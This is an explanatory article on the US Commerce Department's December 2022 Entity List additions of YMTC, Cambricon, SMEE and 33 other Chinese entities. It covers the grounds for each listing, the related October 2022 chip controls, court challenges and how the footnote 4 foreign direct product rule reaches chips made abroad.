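# The December 2022 US Entity List additions: YMTC, Cambricon and 34 other entities

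## What the rule did and the controls it followed

On 15 December 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department, announced that it was adding 36 organizations to its Entity List. Anyone supplying the foreign parties on this list with goods, software or technology under US export jurisdiction needs a license. Thirty-five of the additions are in China, and the other is the Japanese subsidiary of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese memory chip maker that was also added. The 36 also include Cambricon, which designs chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which builds lithography machines, the tools that print circuit patterns onto silicon.

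The rule, *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal* (2022) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 16 December and appeared in the Federal Register on 19 December as 87 FR 77505. Suppliers need a license to provide any of the 36 entities with items under US export jurisdiction, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. For 21 of the 36, including Cambricon, BIS also applied a provision known as footnote 4, which extends the license requirement to many goods made outside the United States. The rule also revised three older Chinese entries.

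### What a listing does to a supplier

The underlying regulations are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting civilian and "dual-use" (both civilian and military) goods, software and technology. They apply only to items "subject to the EAR". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines these as including everything physically in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is. A foreign-made product is also included if controlled US content makes up more than a set share of its value. That share is usually 25 percent for China and most other destinations, though for some sensitive items any amount is enough. Under the foreign direct product (FDP) rules, even a foreign-made product with no US content can be included if its maker used specified technology or software, or equipment derived from them.

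Many ordinary products are subject to the EAR but do not appear on the Commerce Control List, the BIS catalogue of sensitive items, and exporters can usually ship them to Chinese customers without a license. Under the December terms, sending even these products to a listed company requires one. An American company needs a license to sell YMTC standard valves, and so does a reseller in Taiwan or a distributor in China supplying the same American valves. License exceptions, which let exporters ship without applying, are mostly unavailable. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, the requirement also applies when a listed entity is only the purchaser or freight forwarder rather than the final customer.

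The practical meaning of "presumption of denial" is less clear. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that a seller applying for a license under the October 2022 chip rules must supply enough justification and evidence to overcome the presumption, case by case. GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* reports this explanation and adds that BIS has 90 days from registering an application to decide it or refer it to the President.

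The licensing record up to 2023 looks more generous than the phrase suggests. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported BIS figures covering 3,934 applications between 2018 and 2023 that involved a listed party in China. BIS approved 2,641 of them, about two-thirds, worth some \$335 billion. It denied, revoked or returned without action the other 1,293, worth \$545 billion. The unsuccessful applications therefore made up most of the total value, and were on average more than three times as large as the approved ones. Earlier figures, for January to March 2022, had already drawn criticism in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Approved More than \$23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* (2023) quotes the committee's chairman, Michael McCaul, calling the approvals "absolutely astounding".

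Neither set of numbers separates out companies listed on the same terms as YMTC. In a summary of its licensing data, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) noted that some listed entities get case-by-case review for certain items, while others face a presumption of denial for everything. A supplier to one of the 36 probably has less than a two-in-three chance of approval, but the published totals don't show how much less.

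A listing restricts only supply to the entity. It does not by itself stop anyone from buying the entity's products, and BIS has no jurisdiction over imports into the United States. It also does not freeze assets, which the Treasury Department does through a separate list, the List of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons. Banks may wire money to a listed company if the payment has no connection to an unlawful export. However, BIS treats any dealing with a listed company as a red flag, and a buyer of US-origin goods from one should check how the company got them.

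The listing also covers only the legal entity it names. That includes the entity's branches and operating divisions, but under Bureau of Industry and Security guidance it excludes separately incorporated subsidiaries, parents and sister companies, unless they act as a front or agent for the listed firm. The December rule therefore lists ten separate companies with "Cambricon" in their names.

### The October 2022 controls

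On 7 October 2022, ten weeks before the December rule, BIS released a much broader set of restrictions on China's access to advanced computing. The restrictions have three main parts, and the December rule developed directly from the third.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created new control-list entries for high-performance chips and for computers containing them. It required a license to send either to China, with a presumption of denial in most cases. BIS (2022) expected these hardware controls alone to generate about 1,600 extra license applications a year.

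Next came two end uses. A supplier who knows that certain items will go into a supercomputer in China needs a license, and the rule defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of double-precision computing power (100 quadrillion calculations a second), or 200 at single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. A similar control covers chip factories in China that make advanced products. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the thresholds:

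- logic chips with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometers or below
- DRAM, the working memory of computers, at a half-pitch of 18 nanometers or less
- NAND flash, the storage memory that YMTC makes, with 128 layers or more

BIS supplemented this second control with others on chipmaking equipment, on items for making such equipment in China, and on Americans who help advanced Chinese factories, even with goods that are not subject to the EAR.

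The third part was footnote 4, which BIS attached to 28 Chinese organizations that it had put on the Entity List between 2015 and 2021, including seven national supercomputing centers and the chip designer Phytium. Supplying these organizations with anything subject to the EAR already required a license. The footnote made more foreign-made items subject to the EAR, because many supercomputer components that depend on US technology are made outside the United States, and BIS judged that conventional controls would miss them. Footnote 4 applies according to who is involved in the transaction, unlike the October package's separate "advanced computing" FDP rule, which applies according to what the product is and whether it is bound for China.

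### What a list of names adds

Despite the breadth of the October controls, BIS still had reason to name individual companies in December, partly because controls based on technical thresholds don't cover products that fall below them. After October, Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, produced versions of its restricted A100 and H100 for the Chinese market by cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts. An entity listing that covers all items can't be avoided by lowering a chip's performance. The October control on NAND plants also uses a threshold. It applies if a plant makes chips with 128 layers or more, so a supplier has to know or find out what the plant makes. Since the December listing, whether a supplier to YMTC needs a license no longer depends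 on what YMTC's plants make.

Listing entities by name also helps when the end use is hard to determine. In the October rule, BIS argued that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to break down the barriers between commercial and defense industries, makes it harder to tell which items are going to restricted uses. Controls that depend on the exporter's knowledge are weak in those conditions, and checking a customer's name against a list is much easier than establishing the end use.

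A list, by contrast, covers only the firms named on it, and firms can restructure. The Congressional Research Service cites Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, which sold its Honor business to a government consortium in November 2020, reportedly along with research teams and design capabilities. BIS never listed Honor, which resumed partnerships with US suppliers. The memory maker Changxin was still unlisted in September 2025 and could still buy American chipmaking tools. Product controls and the list can each catch some of what the other misses, which is a decent argument for having both.

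BIS officials presented the December rule as a follow-up to the October controls. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022), Alan Estevez, the under secretary who ran the bureau, said, "Today we are building on the actions we took in October." He described the aim as restricting China's ability to use AI and advanced computing for military modernization and human rights abuses. Thea Rozman Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, also described the new listings as following on from the rule of 7 October. The description fits the 21 footnote 4 entities best, since BIS used on them a tool that it had created in October. It fits some of the others loosely, such as a company listed for helping to supply Iran's drone and missile production.

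### The Unverified List and the companion rule

A second set of measures from October to December concerned inspections. BIS carries out end-use checks, before or after a shipment, to confirm that a foreign recipient is legitimate and is using the goods as stated. If it cannot complete a check to its satisfaction, it may put the recipient on the Unverified List, which is less restrictive than the Entity List. Trade with a listed recipient can continue, but exporters cannot use license exceptions, must obtain a signed statement from the recipient for shipments that need no license, and must file electronic records of every export of physical goods.

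A check can fail because the recipient cannot be found at its stated address or cannot produce the goods, or because the host government does not schedule the visit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), also released on 7 October, addressed the second problem by making a government's sustained lack of cooperation a ground for putting a company on the Entity List, even where the risk arises from circumstances outside the company's control. Under an accompanying memorandum from Matthew Axelrod, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, BIS starts the process of adding a company to the Unverified List if government inaction still blocks a check 60 days after BIS requests it. After a further 60 days without a check, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

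BIS added 31 Chinese parties, including YMTC, to the Unverified List that day. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* noted that the second 60-day period began immediately for parties already on the list. That period therefore ended on 6 December, nine days before BIS announced the 36 Entity List additions.

The Federal Register's *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022), released with the main rule, moved nine Russian organizations from the Unverified List to the Entity List because Russia had prevented checks for 60 days or more. It also removed 27 other parties from the Unverified List, 26 in China and one in Pakistan, because BIS had verified them. BIS had added at least ten of the Chinese parties, including ShanghaiTech University, only in October. Axelrod said the policy was "yielding results", and the speed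 of those removals supports his claim for the Chinese parties.

SMEE was one of the 26 Chinese parties that BIS cleared from the Unverified List, but BIS added it to the Entity List in a rule released the same day, so only 25 left the restricted lists. An end-use check confirms a company's identity and that its goods are where it said they would be, so a company can pass one even if the US government objects to its work. YMTC also left the Unverified List, but only because BIS does not keep a company on both lists at once. BIS stated that neither company's Entity listing was related to a blocked check. The 60-day policy accounts for the nine Russian listings but none of the 36.

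### How the rule took effect

Suppliers had almost no time to adjust. A savings clause let a shipment continue without a license only if it was already aboard a carrier on its way to a port on 16 December, under an actual order, so goods still in a warehouse did not qualify.

BIS issued the December rule as a final rule, without public comment. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, exempts such rules from the usual requirements of advance notice, comment and a delay before they take effect. BIS had invited comments on the October chip controls, but only after issuing them. It told GAO that it issued those controls before taking comments to avoid stockpiling, and the same worry applies to any company that learns it is about to lose its suppliers.

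The End-User Review Committee decides which entities to list. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. To list an entity, the committee needs reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that the entity is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Those facts may come from outside government. *U.S. Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High-Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List* (2022), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, noted that submissions from companies and think tanks had prompted a growing number of listings in the preceding years.

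A listed company can ask the committee in writing to remove or change its entry, but the license requirement stays in force while the committee considers the request. The committee can add an entity by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

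## Which entities were listed and on what grounds

BIS sorted the 36 entities into six groups and stated a ground for each. It listed 30 of them, in three of the groups, for supporting China's military modernization.

| Entities | Number | Stated ground | Footnote 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Cambricon companies, the Institute of Computing Technology, CETC's 28th Institute and others | 21 | Acquiring US-origin items for China's military modernization, as "major" AI-chip entities with government ties | Yes |
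| SMEE and the Shanghai Integrated Circuit Research and Development Center | 2 | Acquiring US-origin items for China's military modernization | No |
| AVIC's composites institute and six others | 7 | The same, with ties to hypersonic weapons, missile radomes and similar work | No |
| YMTC, its Japanese unit, Hefei Core Storage and PXW | 4 | Risk of diversion to companies already on the Entity List | No |
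| Beijing UniStrong | 1 | Helping to export US electronics illegally to Iran for drones and missiles | No |
| Tiandy | 1 | Surveillance in Xinjiang, and procurement for Iran's Revolutionary Guard | No |
| **Total** | **36** | | **21** |

BIS also split up its existing entry for the 13th Institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military-electronics group. It tightened the terms for the institute and one subordinate body because both were still contracting to supply Russia.

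### The 21 "AI chip" entities

Ten of the 21 are Cambricon companies, which are all part of one business. Two brothers, Chen Tianshi and Chen Yunji, founded Cambricon in 2016 after working on AI processors at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology in Beijing, which is also one of the 21. Cambricon designs chips for training and running AI models and pays other firms to manufacture them.

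Six more are CETC's 28th Institute, in Nanjing, and five associated companies. The institute develops command-and-control systems for the Chinese military. One of the companies is named after the institute, and the other four have "LES" in their names. Addresses published by the Bureau of Industry and Security also help connect the group, since the institute, CETC LES Information System Group and Nanjing LES Electronic Equipment all have premises on the same Nanjing street.

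The last four are CETC Cloud, Nanjing Aixi, Guangdong Qinzhi, and a laboratory at the military's National University of Defense Technology. BIS published little about the companies Nanjing Aixi and Guangdong Qinzhi beyond their names and addresses.

BIS described all 21 as major entities in the research, manufacture and sale of AI chips. The description fits Cambricon, except that it doesn't manufacture chips. It is defensible for the Institute of Computing Technology, a general computing institute where Cambricon's technology began, but it fits the 28th Institute and its affiliates poorly. Nanjing LES Information Technology, for example, is best known for air traffic control systems, and a university laboratory for information systems engineering isn't obviously a chip business either.

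BIS added that the 21 "are, or have close ties to, government organizations" supporting the military and defense industry. This description fits the CETC companies and the university laboratory much better than "leading Chinese AI-chip makers" does. The group is probably best understood as one AI-chip company, the research institute it came from and a cluster of defense-electronics organizations.

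### The other military listings

SMEE, founded in 2002, is China's main developer of lithography machines, a market that the Dutch company ASML dominates. The Shanghai Integrated Circuit Research and Development Center is a state-backed organization that works on chip manufacturing processes. BIS explained both listings in a single sentence, saying that the two entities had acquired or tried to acquire US-origin items in support of military modernization. It named no weapons program, military customer or purchase. It also did not claim that the purchases were illegal, which the standard for listing does not require.

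BIS gave somewhat more detail about the group of seven, which includes Shanghai Suowei, also known as Sysware, and a composite structures institute of AVIC, the state-owned aircraft maker. BIS cited work on hypersonic weapons, models of vehicles in hypersonic flight, radomes (protective covers for radar antennas) for ballistic missiles, and software that simulates weapons and the damage they do. It also cited support for projects tied to the Chinese air force and navy. It attributed these activities to the seven collectively, without saying which entity did what. A reader can guess that the composites institute makes the radomes, but most of the others are hard to match to an activity.

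### UniStrong and Tiandy

The accusation against Beijing UniStrong, a satellite-navigation company, is the most specific of the six and the only one in which BIS alleged an illegal export. BIS said the company facilitated the illegal export of US-origin electronics to Iran, where they went into drones and missile systems used in attacks across the Middle East. BIS also gave the items' Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), 7A994, which is the US control-list code for lower-sensitivity navigation and avionics equipment.

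Tianjin Tiandi Weiye Technologies, or Tiandy, makes video surveillance equipment. BIS listed it for its role in the repression and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, and for helping to procure US-origin items for Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. IPVM, a video surveillance trade publication, had reported a year earlier that the Guard was among Tiandy's customers.

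### YMTC, PXW and the risk of diversion

Diversion means that goods end up with someone other than the approved or declared recipient. BIS listed four companies because it thought diversion might happen, not because it had found that diversion had occurred.

YMTC, the most prominent of the four, was founded in Wuhan in 2016, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Flash Memory Maker YMTC Sues US Defense Department Over Military Designation* (2025). By 2022 it had become China's leading maker of flash memory. It was under political pressure in Washington well before December. The Financial Times reported in April 2022 that the Commerce Department was examining claims that YMTC had broken export rules by supplying Huawei. In September, after reports that Apple might put YMTC chips in iPhones, the senators Mark Warner, Marco Rubio, Chuck Schumer and John Cornyn asked the director of national intelligence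 to review the security risks. BIS put YMTC on the Unverified List on 7 October.

Congress also restricted YMTC that month. Section 5949 of the annual defense authorization act bars federal agencies from buying products that contain chips from YMTC or two other Chinese chipmakers, SMIC and Changxin. The House passed the act on 8 December. The Senate passed it on 15 December, the day BIS announced the listing, and President Biden signed it on 23 December. The ban takes effect five years later, in December 2027.

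The three measures addressed different concerns, though their dates could suggest a single campaign and the pressure may well have mattered. The procurement ban concerns Chinese chips inside US government systems, which an export control cannot keep out. BIS made the Unverified listing because it could not confirm basic facts about the company. For the Entity listing, BIS cited a risk of diversion to listed parties including Huawei and Hikvision, a surveillance-camera maker that it had listed in 2019 over Xinjiang. It expressly said that a blocked end-use check was not the reason.

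The rule mentions only a "risk of diversion", so it isn't entirely clear what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) feared YMTC would divert. The BIS press release referred to items "produced by these entities", which suggests that BIS was worried more about YMTC's own memory chips reaching Huawei than about American machinery being diverted from YMTC's factory. BIS already restricted the supply of many foreign-made chips to Huawei if their makers had used US technology.

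BIS used the same explanation for YMTC's Japanese subsidiary and for Hefei Core Storage Electronic, but did not describe Hefei Core's business or any connection it had to YMTC.

BIS listed PXW Semiconductor Manufactory, also known as Pengxinwei, on a separate ground, that it might divert items to "a party on the BIS Entity List". BIS did not name the party, but press reports suggested it was Huawei. Bloomberg reported in October 2022 that a former Huawei executive ran PXW, that the start-up was building a chip factory near Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, and that Huawei was likely to buy most of its output. The addresses in the rule are in Longgang, the Shenzhen district where Huawei has its headquarters, which is consistent with Bloomberg's account but does not prove it.

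Whether a company was listed for past conduct or future risk affects how it can respond. UniStrong could in principle show that an export never happened or that someone else arranged it. A clean record would not clear YMTC in the same way, because it does not rule out a future sale to Huawei. YMTC would do better to reduce that risk, for example by tracking where its chips go. The distinction makes no difference to suppliers, since the license requirement and presumption of denial are the same for both companies.

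### The evidence behind a listing

The End-User Review Committee's standard of "specific and articulable facts" is low. American courts use the same phrase for what police need to briefly stop someone on suspicion, which is far less than the proof required at trial. The committee must be able to point to concrete facts, but it does not have to show that its conclusion is more likely right than wrong.

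BIS also doesn't have to publish the facts behind a listing. For most of the 36, its public explanation is a few sentences covering a whole group, with no dates, transactions or named witnesses. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, since a detailed account could expose intelligence sources or tell a company which of its suppliers BIS is watching. But it means outsiders can't judge whether the evidence against SMEE, for example, was strong.

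In September 2023 the law firm Husch Blackwell, acting for YMTC, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the final proposals on which the committee had based the listings of YMTC and its Japanese unit. A year later the firm sued, as its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024) records. BIS identified 553 relevant pages and at first withheld them all. WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025) reports that BIS later released ten pages in full, 124 in part and then seven more. About three-quarters of the pages were still withheld in full.

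BIS argued that some of the material was top secret and that its export-control statute protected other parts. In October 2025 Judge John Bates found both justifications inadequate as presented. BIS had asserted that disclosure would cause "grave damage" without explaining why, and it had read the statute's secrecy provision too broadly. Bates denied both sides' requests for judgment and did not order BIS to release the documents, so BIS could still offer a better justification for withholding them.

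YMTC has also questioned who decided to list it. For the other new listings, BIS wrote that "the ERC determined" to add the entity, but for YMTC, its Japanese unit and Hefei Core Storage, it wrote that "the agencies represented on the ERC" did so. In a complaint described in Export Compliance Daily's *US Relied on Inaccurate Information From Competitor for Entity Listing, YMTC Says* (2025), YMTC called the phrase anomalous and questioned whether the committee had held the required majority vote. The same paragraph of the rule also refers to "this request" where the paragraph on PXW has "this determination". The wording is odd enough to justify the question. It could reflect a decision by more senior officials or just careless drafting, and the published text doesn't show which.

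The complaint also alleges that the proposals contained inaccurate or misleading information that came, directly or indirectly, from YMTC's competitors. YMTC has not been able to show this because the proposals are still largely secret. In a related case, YMTC sued its American rival Micron, accusing it of supporting claims that YMTC's chips threaten US security. A judge dismissed that suit with prejudice, so YMTC cannot file it again, according to *Micron Scores Complete Dismissal of Lanham Act Case*, an announcement by Micron's lawyers, Hueston Hennigan.

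### Challenging a listing in court

The federal appeals court in Washington issued the leading decision, *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022), five months before the December rule. Judge Katsas's opinion concerned a spinning mill in Xinjiang that the Commerce Department had listed in 2020 for using forced labor, which the company denied.

Companies normally challenge a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge ask whether the agency had adequate evidence and explained itself properly. The Export Control Reform Act rules out such review for Entity listings. What remains is a claim that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. To win, a company must show three things:

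- Congress did not expressly forbid this kind of review.
- The company has no other procedure for raising the claim.
- The agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition in the statute that is "clear and mandatory".

Courts have compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass", the desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.

Changji Esquel argued that Congress had authorized the list for threats such as weapons proliferation, terrorism and hostile military programs, and that human rights appear elsewhere in the statute. The court replied that a catch-all provision lets the department take other actions needed to carry out the law, whose aims include protecting human rights, and that nothing clearly prohibited the listing. The ruling supports the ground that BIS later used for Tiandy. The military listings had a clearer legal basis, because the main provision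 covers military programs that threaten the United States.

The company also argued that the department had not produced "specific and articulable facts", as its own regulation requires. The court doubted that breaking a regulation could ever support an *ultra vires* claim. Even if it could, Katsas wrote, judges would not weigh the evidence or the quality of the explanation, since that would restore the review that Congress had excluded. The ruling is unfavorable to YMTC, because its complaints that the facts were wrong and that the committee may not have voted properly are the kind the court declined to examine.

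The law has changed since then, but perhaps not in a way that helps listed companies. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, warns that this exposes agencies such as BIS to legal challenges because they rely heavily on broad terms like "national security". But the *Changji Esquel* court had treated *ultra vires* review as even more favorable to the government than *Chevron*, and had added further deference on foreign policy and security. *Out of Control*, an article in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, criticizes BIS's expanding use of the list but still considers domestic lawsuits "relative long shots".

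Companies have had more success against the Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies, which courts can review in the ordinary way. The chip-equipment maker AMEC left that list in 2024 after suing, as Caixin Global notes, but the lidar maker Hesai lost its case in July 2025. In August 2026 the same appeals court gave the drone maker DJI a partial victory in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (opinion by Judge Garcia, 2026) because of the lack of a publicly stated rationale, according to Law360's *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit*. A company on the Entity List can hardly use that argument after *Changji Esquel*.

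### Attempts at removal

In 2024, YMTC asked BIS to remove it from the Entity List after an internal investigation that it says found no export violations and no basis for the alleged diversion risk. It gave BIS sales records and technical information, and in May 2025 it sent a paper describing its existing safeguards and others it was willing to adopt. On 5 December 2025 it sued the Commerce Department over the Entity List designation and the Defense Department over its place on the Pentagon's list, as Scarcella reported for Reuters. There is no sign of a ruling in the Commerce case yet, and BIS does not appear to have removed any of the 36 entities.

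The committee reviews the whole list every year, and any member department can propose a change at any time, so the company does not have to initiate a removal. For YMTC, the unanimity rule is a serious obstacle because the Defense Department, which has a vote, designated it a Chinese military company in January 2024 and reaffirmed the designation in 2025. Some members of Congress have also urged the commerce secretary to strengthen the Entity List restrictions on YMTC, in a letter presented in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick*.

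## How footnote 4 reaches goods made outside the United States

BIS applied footnote 4 to 21 of the 36 entities. Under this footnote, a chip made in Taiwan by a Taiwanese company, with no American parts, can fall under US law because of the machines in the factory and who the customer is.

The Bureau of Industry and Security set the conditions in § 734.9(e)(2) of the EAR, which took effect on 21 October 2022. Footnote 4 applies only if an item meets two tests, one about how it was made and one about who is involved in the deal.

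### The product test

An item passes the product test if it is the "direct product" (the immediate result) of technology or software that is subject to the EAR and classified under one of the listed ECCNs. It also passes if the plant that made it, or a "major component" of that plant, is itself the direct product of listed US-origin technology or software. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a major component as equipment essential to producing the item, including testing equipment. One such machine is enough, even if it was built outside the United States, as long as it is the direct product of listed US-origin technology or software.

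The October 2022 list had 18 codes covering software and technology (know-how such as designs and process instructions) for electronics, computers, telecommunications and information security. Some cover sensitive material, such as know-how for producing advanced chipmaking tools. Others, such as 3E991, cover the know-how behind ordinary chip-factory equipment, which BIS otherwise controls only lightly. These lower-level codes make the test very broad, because few chip factories operate without equipment derived from American technology.

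The test also has no minimum share of US value, unlike the 25 percent rule for foreign products with American content. The finished item's type and performance don't matter either.

By April 2026, BIS had added eight codes to the list, all in electronics, for a total of 26. Unlike the original footnote 4 text, the current wording refers to a "complete plant" and specifies that the plant must be outside the United States.

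### The end-user test and the license requirement

The end-user test applies if the supplier has "knowledge" that a footnote 4 entity is a party to the transaction, for example as purchaser, intermediate consignee, ultimate consignee or end user. It also applies if the supplier knows that the item will go into, or help to develop or produce, any part, component or equipment that a footnote 4 entity produces, purchases or orders.

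Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer knowledge when a supplier deliberately avoids the facts. A supplier therefore can't escape the rule by declining to ask an obvious question. But a supplier deceived by its customer may not have knowledge.

Passing both tests makes an item subject to the EAR, and a separate provision, § 744.11(a)(2)(ii), then requires the license. In its October 2022 form, it prohibits anyone from doing any of the following without one:

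- reexporting the item from one foreign country to another
- exporting it from the foreign country where it was made
- transferring it within a single foreign country

BIS lists the license review policy in each entity's entry. For the 21 entities added in December, the policy is a presumption of denial. Some of the companies that received footnote 4 in October have slightly softer terms. For instance, BIS reviews applications to supply the AI companies SenseTime and iFlytek case by case if the items are needed to detect or treat infectious disease.

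### A Taiwanese chip for Cambricon

Suppose Cambricon designs a processor and orders it from a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, in Taiwan. The foundry uses American etching machines. Its compliance staff would work through the rule roughly as follows:

1. **The customer.** The buyer is one of the ten listed Cambricon companies, and its entry carries footnote 4.
2. **The product.** The etching machines are essential to making the chip, and listed US technology produced them. The chip therefore passes the product test, even though it contains no American parts.
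3. **The end user.** Cambricon is the purchaser, and the foundry knows this because Cambricon's name is on the order.
4. **The license.** The foundry needs permission from BIS to ship the chip from Taiwan to Cambricon, and BIS presumes that it will refuse.

Sending the chips to an unlisted packaging company in Malaysia would not avoid the license requirement, because Cambricon would still be the purchaser. The rule can also apply to companies that never deal with Cambricon. A South Korean memory maker that sells chips to the packaging company needs a license if its chips meet the product test and it knows that they will go into Cambricon's processor.

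The foundry would still need a license if the processor were a weak one meant for a household camera, because footnote 4 has no performance threshold. It could probably ship the same processor to an unlisted Chinese company without a license, since the controls on advanced chips would not cover it.

BIS did not give YMTC footnote 4 in December 2022, so the footnote 4 rule does not make a foreign-made item sold to YMTC subject to the EAR merely because American machines helped to make it. The Taiwanese foundry probably needs no license to sell YMTC a simple controller chip with no US content, though YMTC's supplier of American valves does need one. Other rules can still apply to particular products, including a separate FDP rule for certain advanced chipmaking tools bound for China.

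A foundry in Shanghai that uses American tools is the hardest case. On paper, the rule applies there as it does in Taiwan, because a chip made in China is foreign-produced and the license requirement covers transfers within a country. The foundry would need an American license to deliver a chip to a customer in Beijing.

That requirement is hard to enforce because BIS can't readily inspect the factory without the Chinese government's cooperation. Its main leverage is the threat of adding the foundry to the Entity List, which would restrict the foundry's access to American equipment, parts and servicing. A Taiwanese foundry with American customers and suppliers therefore has strong reasons to comply, while a Chinese foundry that is already listed has much less to lose.

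BIS may have more influence over the Shanghai foundry's foreign suppliers. A South Korean company selling the foundry an inspection machine needs a license if the machine passes the product test and the company knows the foundry will use it on Cambricon's order. But a foundry uses the same machine for many customers, and the seller may never learn whose chips the machine inspects.

### How the other rules differ

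Footnote 4 is one of several FDP rules, and they are easy to confuse.

| Rule | What triggers it | Foreign-made items covered |
|---|---|---|
| Footnote 4, § 734.9(e)(2) | A named entity, such as Cambricon | Any item that passes the product test, whatever its performance |
| Footnote 1, § 734.9(e)(1) | A named entity, mainly Huawei and its affiliates | Nearly the same range, without two encryption codes |
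| Footnote 5, § 734.9(e)(3) | A named entity, or certain advanced chip factories | Chipmaking equipment |
| Advanced computing, § 734.9(h) | The item's specifications and destination | High-performance chips, computers containing them and related technology |

Footnote 4 was modeled on footnote 1 and has very similar wording, but the October 2022 licensing terms were less strict for footnote 1. Suppliers could still use license exceptions if they met the conditions, and BIS reviewed items for telecom systems below the 5G level case by case. The equivalent paragraph for footnote 4 did not provide for any exceptions.

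The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created footnote 5 in December 2024. The footnote covers only chipmaking equipment, but its product test is even easier to meet than footnote 4's. A foreign-made machine can meet that test just by containing a chip from a plant that uses listed US technology, and most modern machines contain chips. The rule also applies when no named entity is involved, if the equipment is going to a plant that makes advanced logic chips or DRAM in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. That part of the rule does not mention NAND flash, YMTC's main product.

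A companion rule assigned footnote 5 to some newly listed companies and some already on the Entity List. The December 2022 entries for the 36 entities may therefore be out of date, and their suppliers of chipmaking equipment should check the current ones.

In October 2022 the advanced computing rule covered chips and computers above set performance levels that were destined for China. It would therefore cover a powerful processor made for an unlisted Chinese start-up, which footnote 4 would not cover. BIS later extended the rule to such items destined for anywhere in the world, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the November 2026 changes kept this scope. Whether a shipment needs a license still depends on where the chip is going and who is receiving it.

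The advanced computing rule can also apply earlier in the process than footnote 4, because it covers chip production technology developed by a company headquartered in China. If Cambricon's processor is powerful enough, Cambricon may need a US license to send the production design from Beijing to Taiwan. Without that license, the foundry may not use the design.

### Unlisted subsidiaries and the Affiliates Rule

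Cambricon could order chips through a subsidiary that BIS had not listed. Unless the subsidiary was a front or agent, BIS would have to show that the foundry knew its chips would go into a listed company's products.

The Affiliates Rule, published on 30 September 2025, was meant to close this gap. It extends Entity List restrictions to foreign companies that are at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed entities. If any of those owners has a footnote 4 designation, footnote 4 also applies to the foreign company.

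If YMTC owned 45 percent of a company and Cambricon owned 5 percent, their combined stake would reach the 50 percent threshold. The company would then be subject to footnote 4 because of Cambricon's stake, even though YMTC did not receive the footnote in December 2022. A supplier would have to trace the company's ownership in some detail to discover this.

The rule expanding end-user controls to affiliates is not currently in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. BIS has not yet considered the public comments on the rule but plans to in later rulemaking.

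Cambricon's majority-owned subsidiaries are not automatically covered for now because the ownership rule is suspended. The rule will come back into force in January unless BIS acts again. The version of § 734.9(e) dated 7 April 2026 includes the ownership language even though the suspension was already in effect, so someone who read only that section would conclude that the subsidiaries were covered.

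### Hidden customers and the foundry presumption

Even if it were in force, the Affiliates Rule would not reach a front company with no ownership link to a listed firm. Such a company could order a chip in Singapore, describe it as an ordinary processor and pass it on to a listed customer in China. A foundry with no reason to suspect this would lack the knowledge that the end-user test requires.

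To make ignorance less likely, BIS can notify a foundry directly that particular items are subject to the EAR and require a license. It also publishes a model certificate that companies can use to warn buyers that an FDP rule might apply to a later sale. BIS originally provided the certificate for the advanced computing rule but now offers it for FDP rules generally. BIS does not treat a signed certificate as sufficient due diligence.

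The most important measure is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), known as the foundry due-diligence rule. It requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted data-center chips. A foundry must now have grounds for treating such a chip as unrestricted, whereas before the rule it could rely more heavily on the customer's description.

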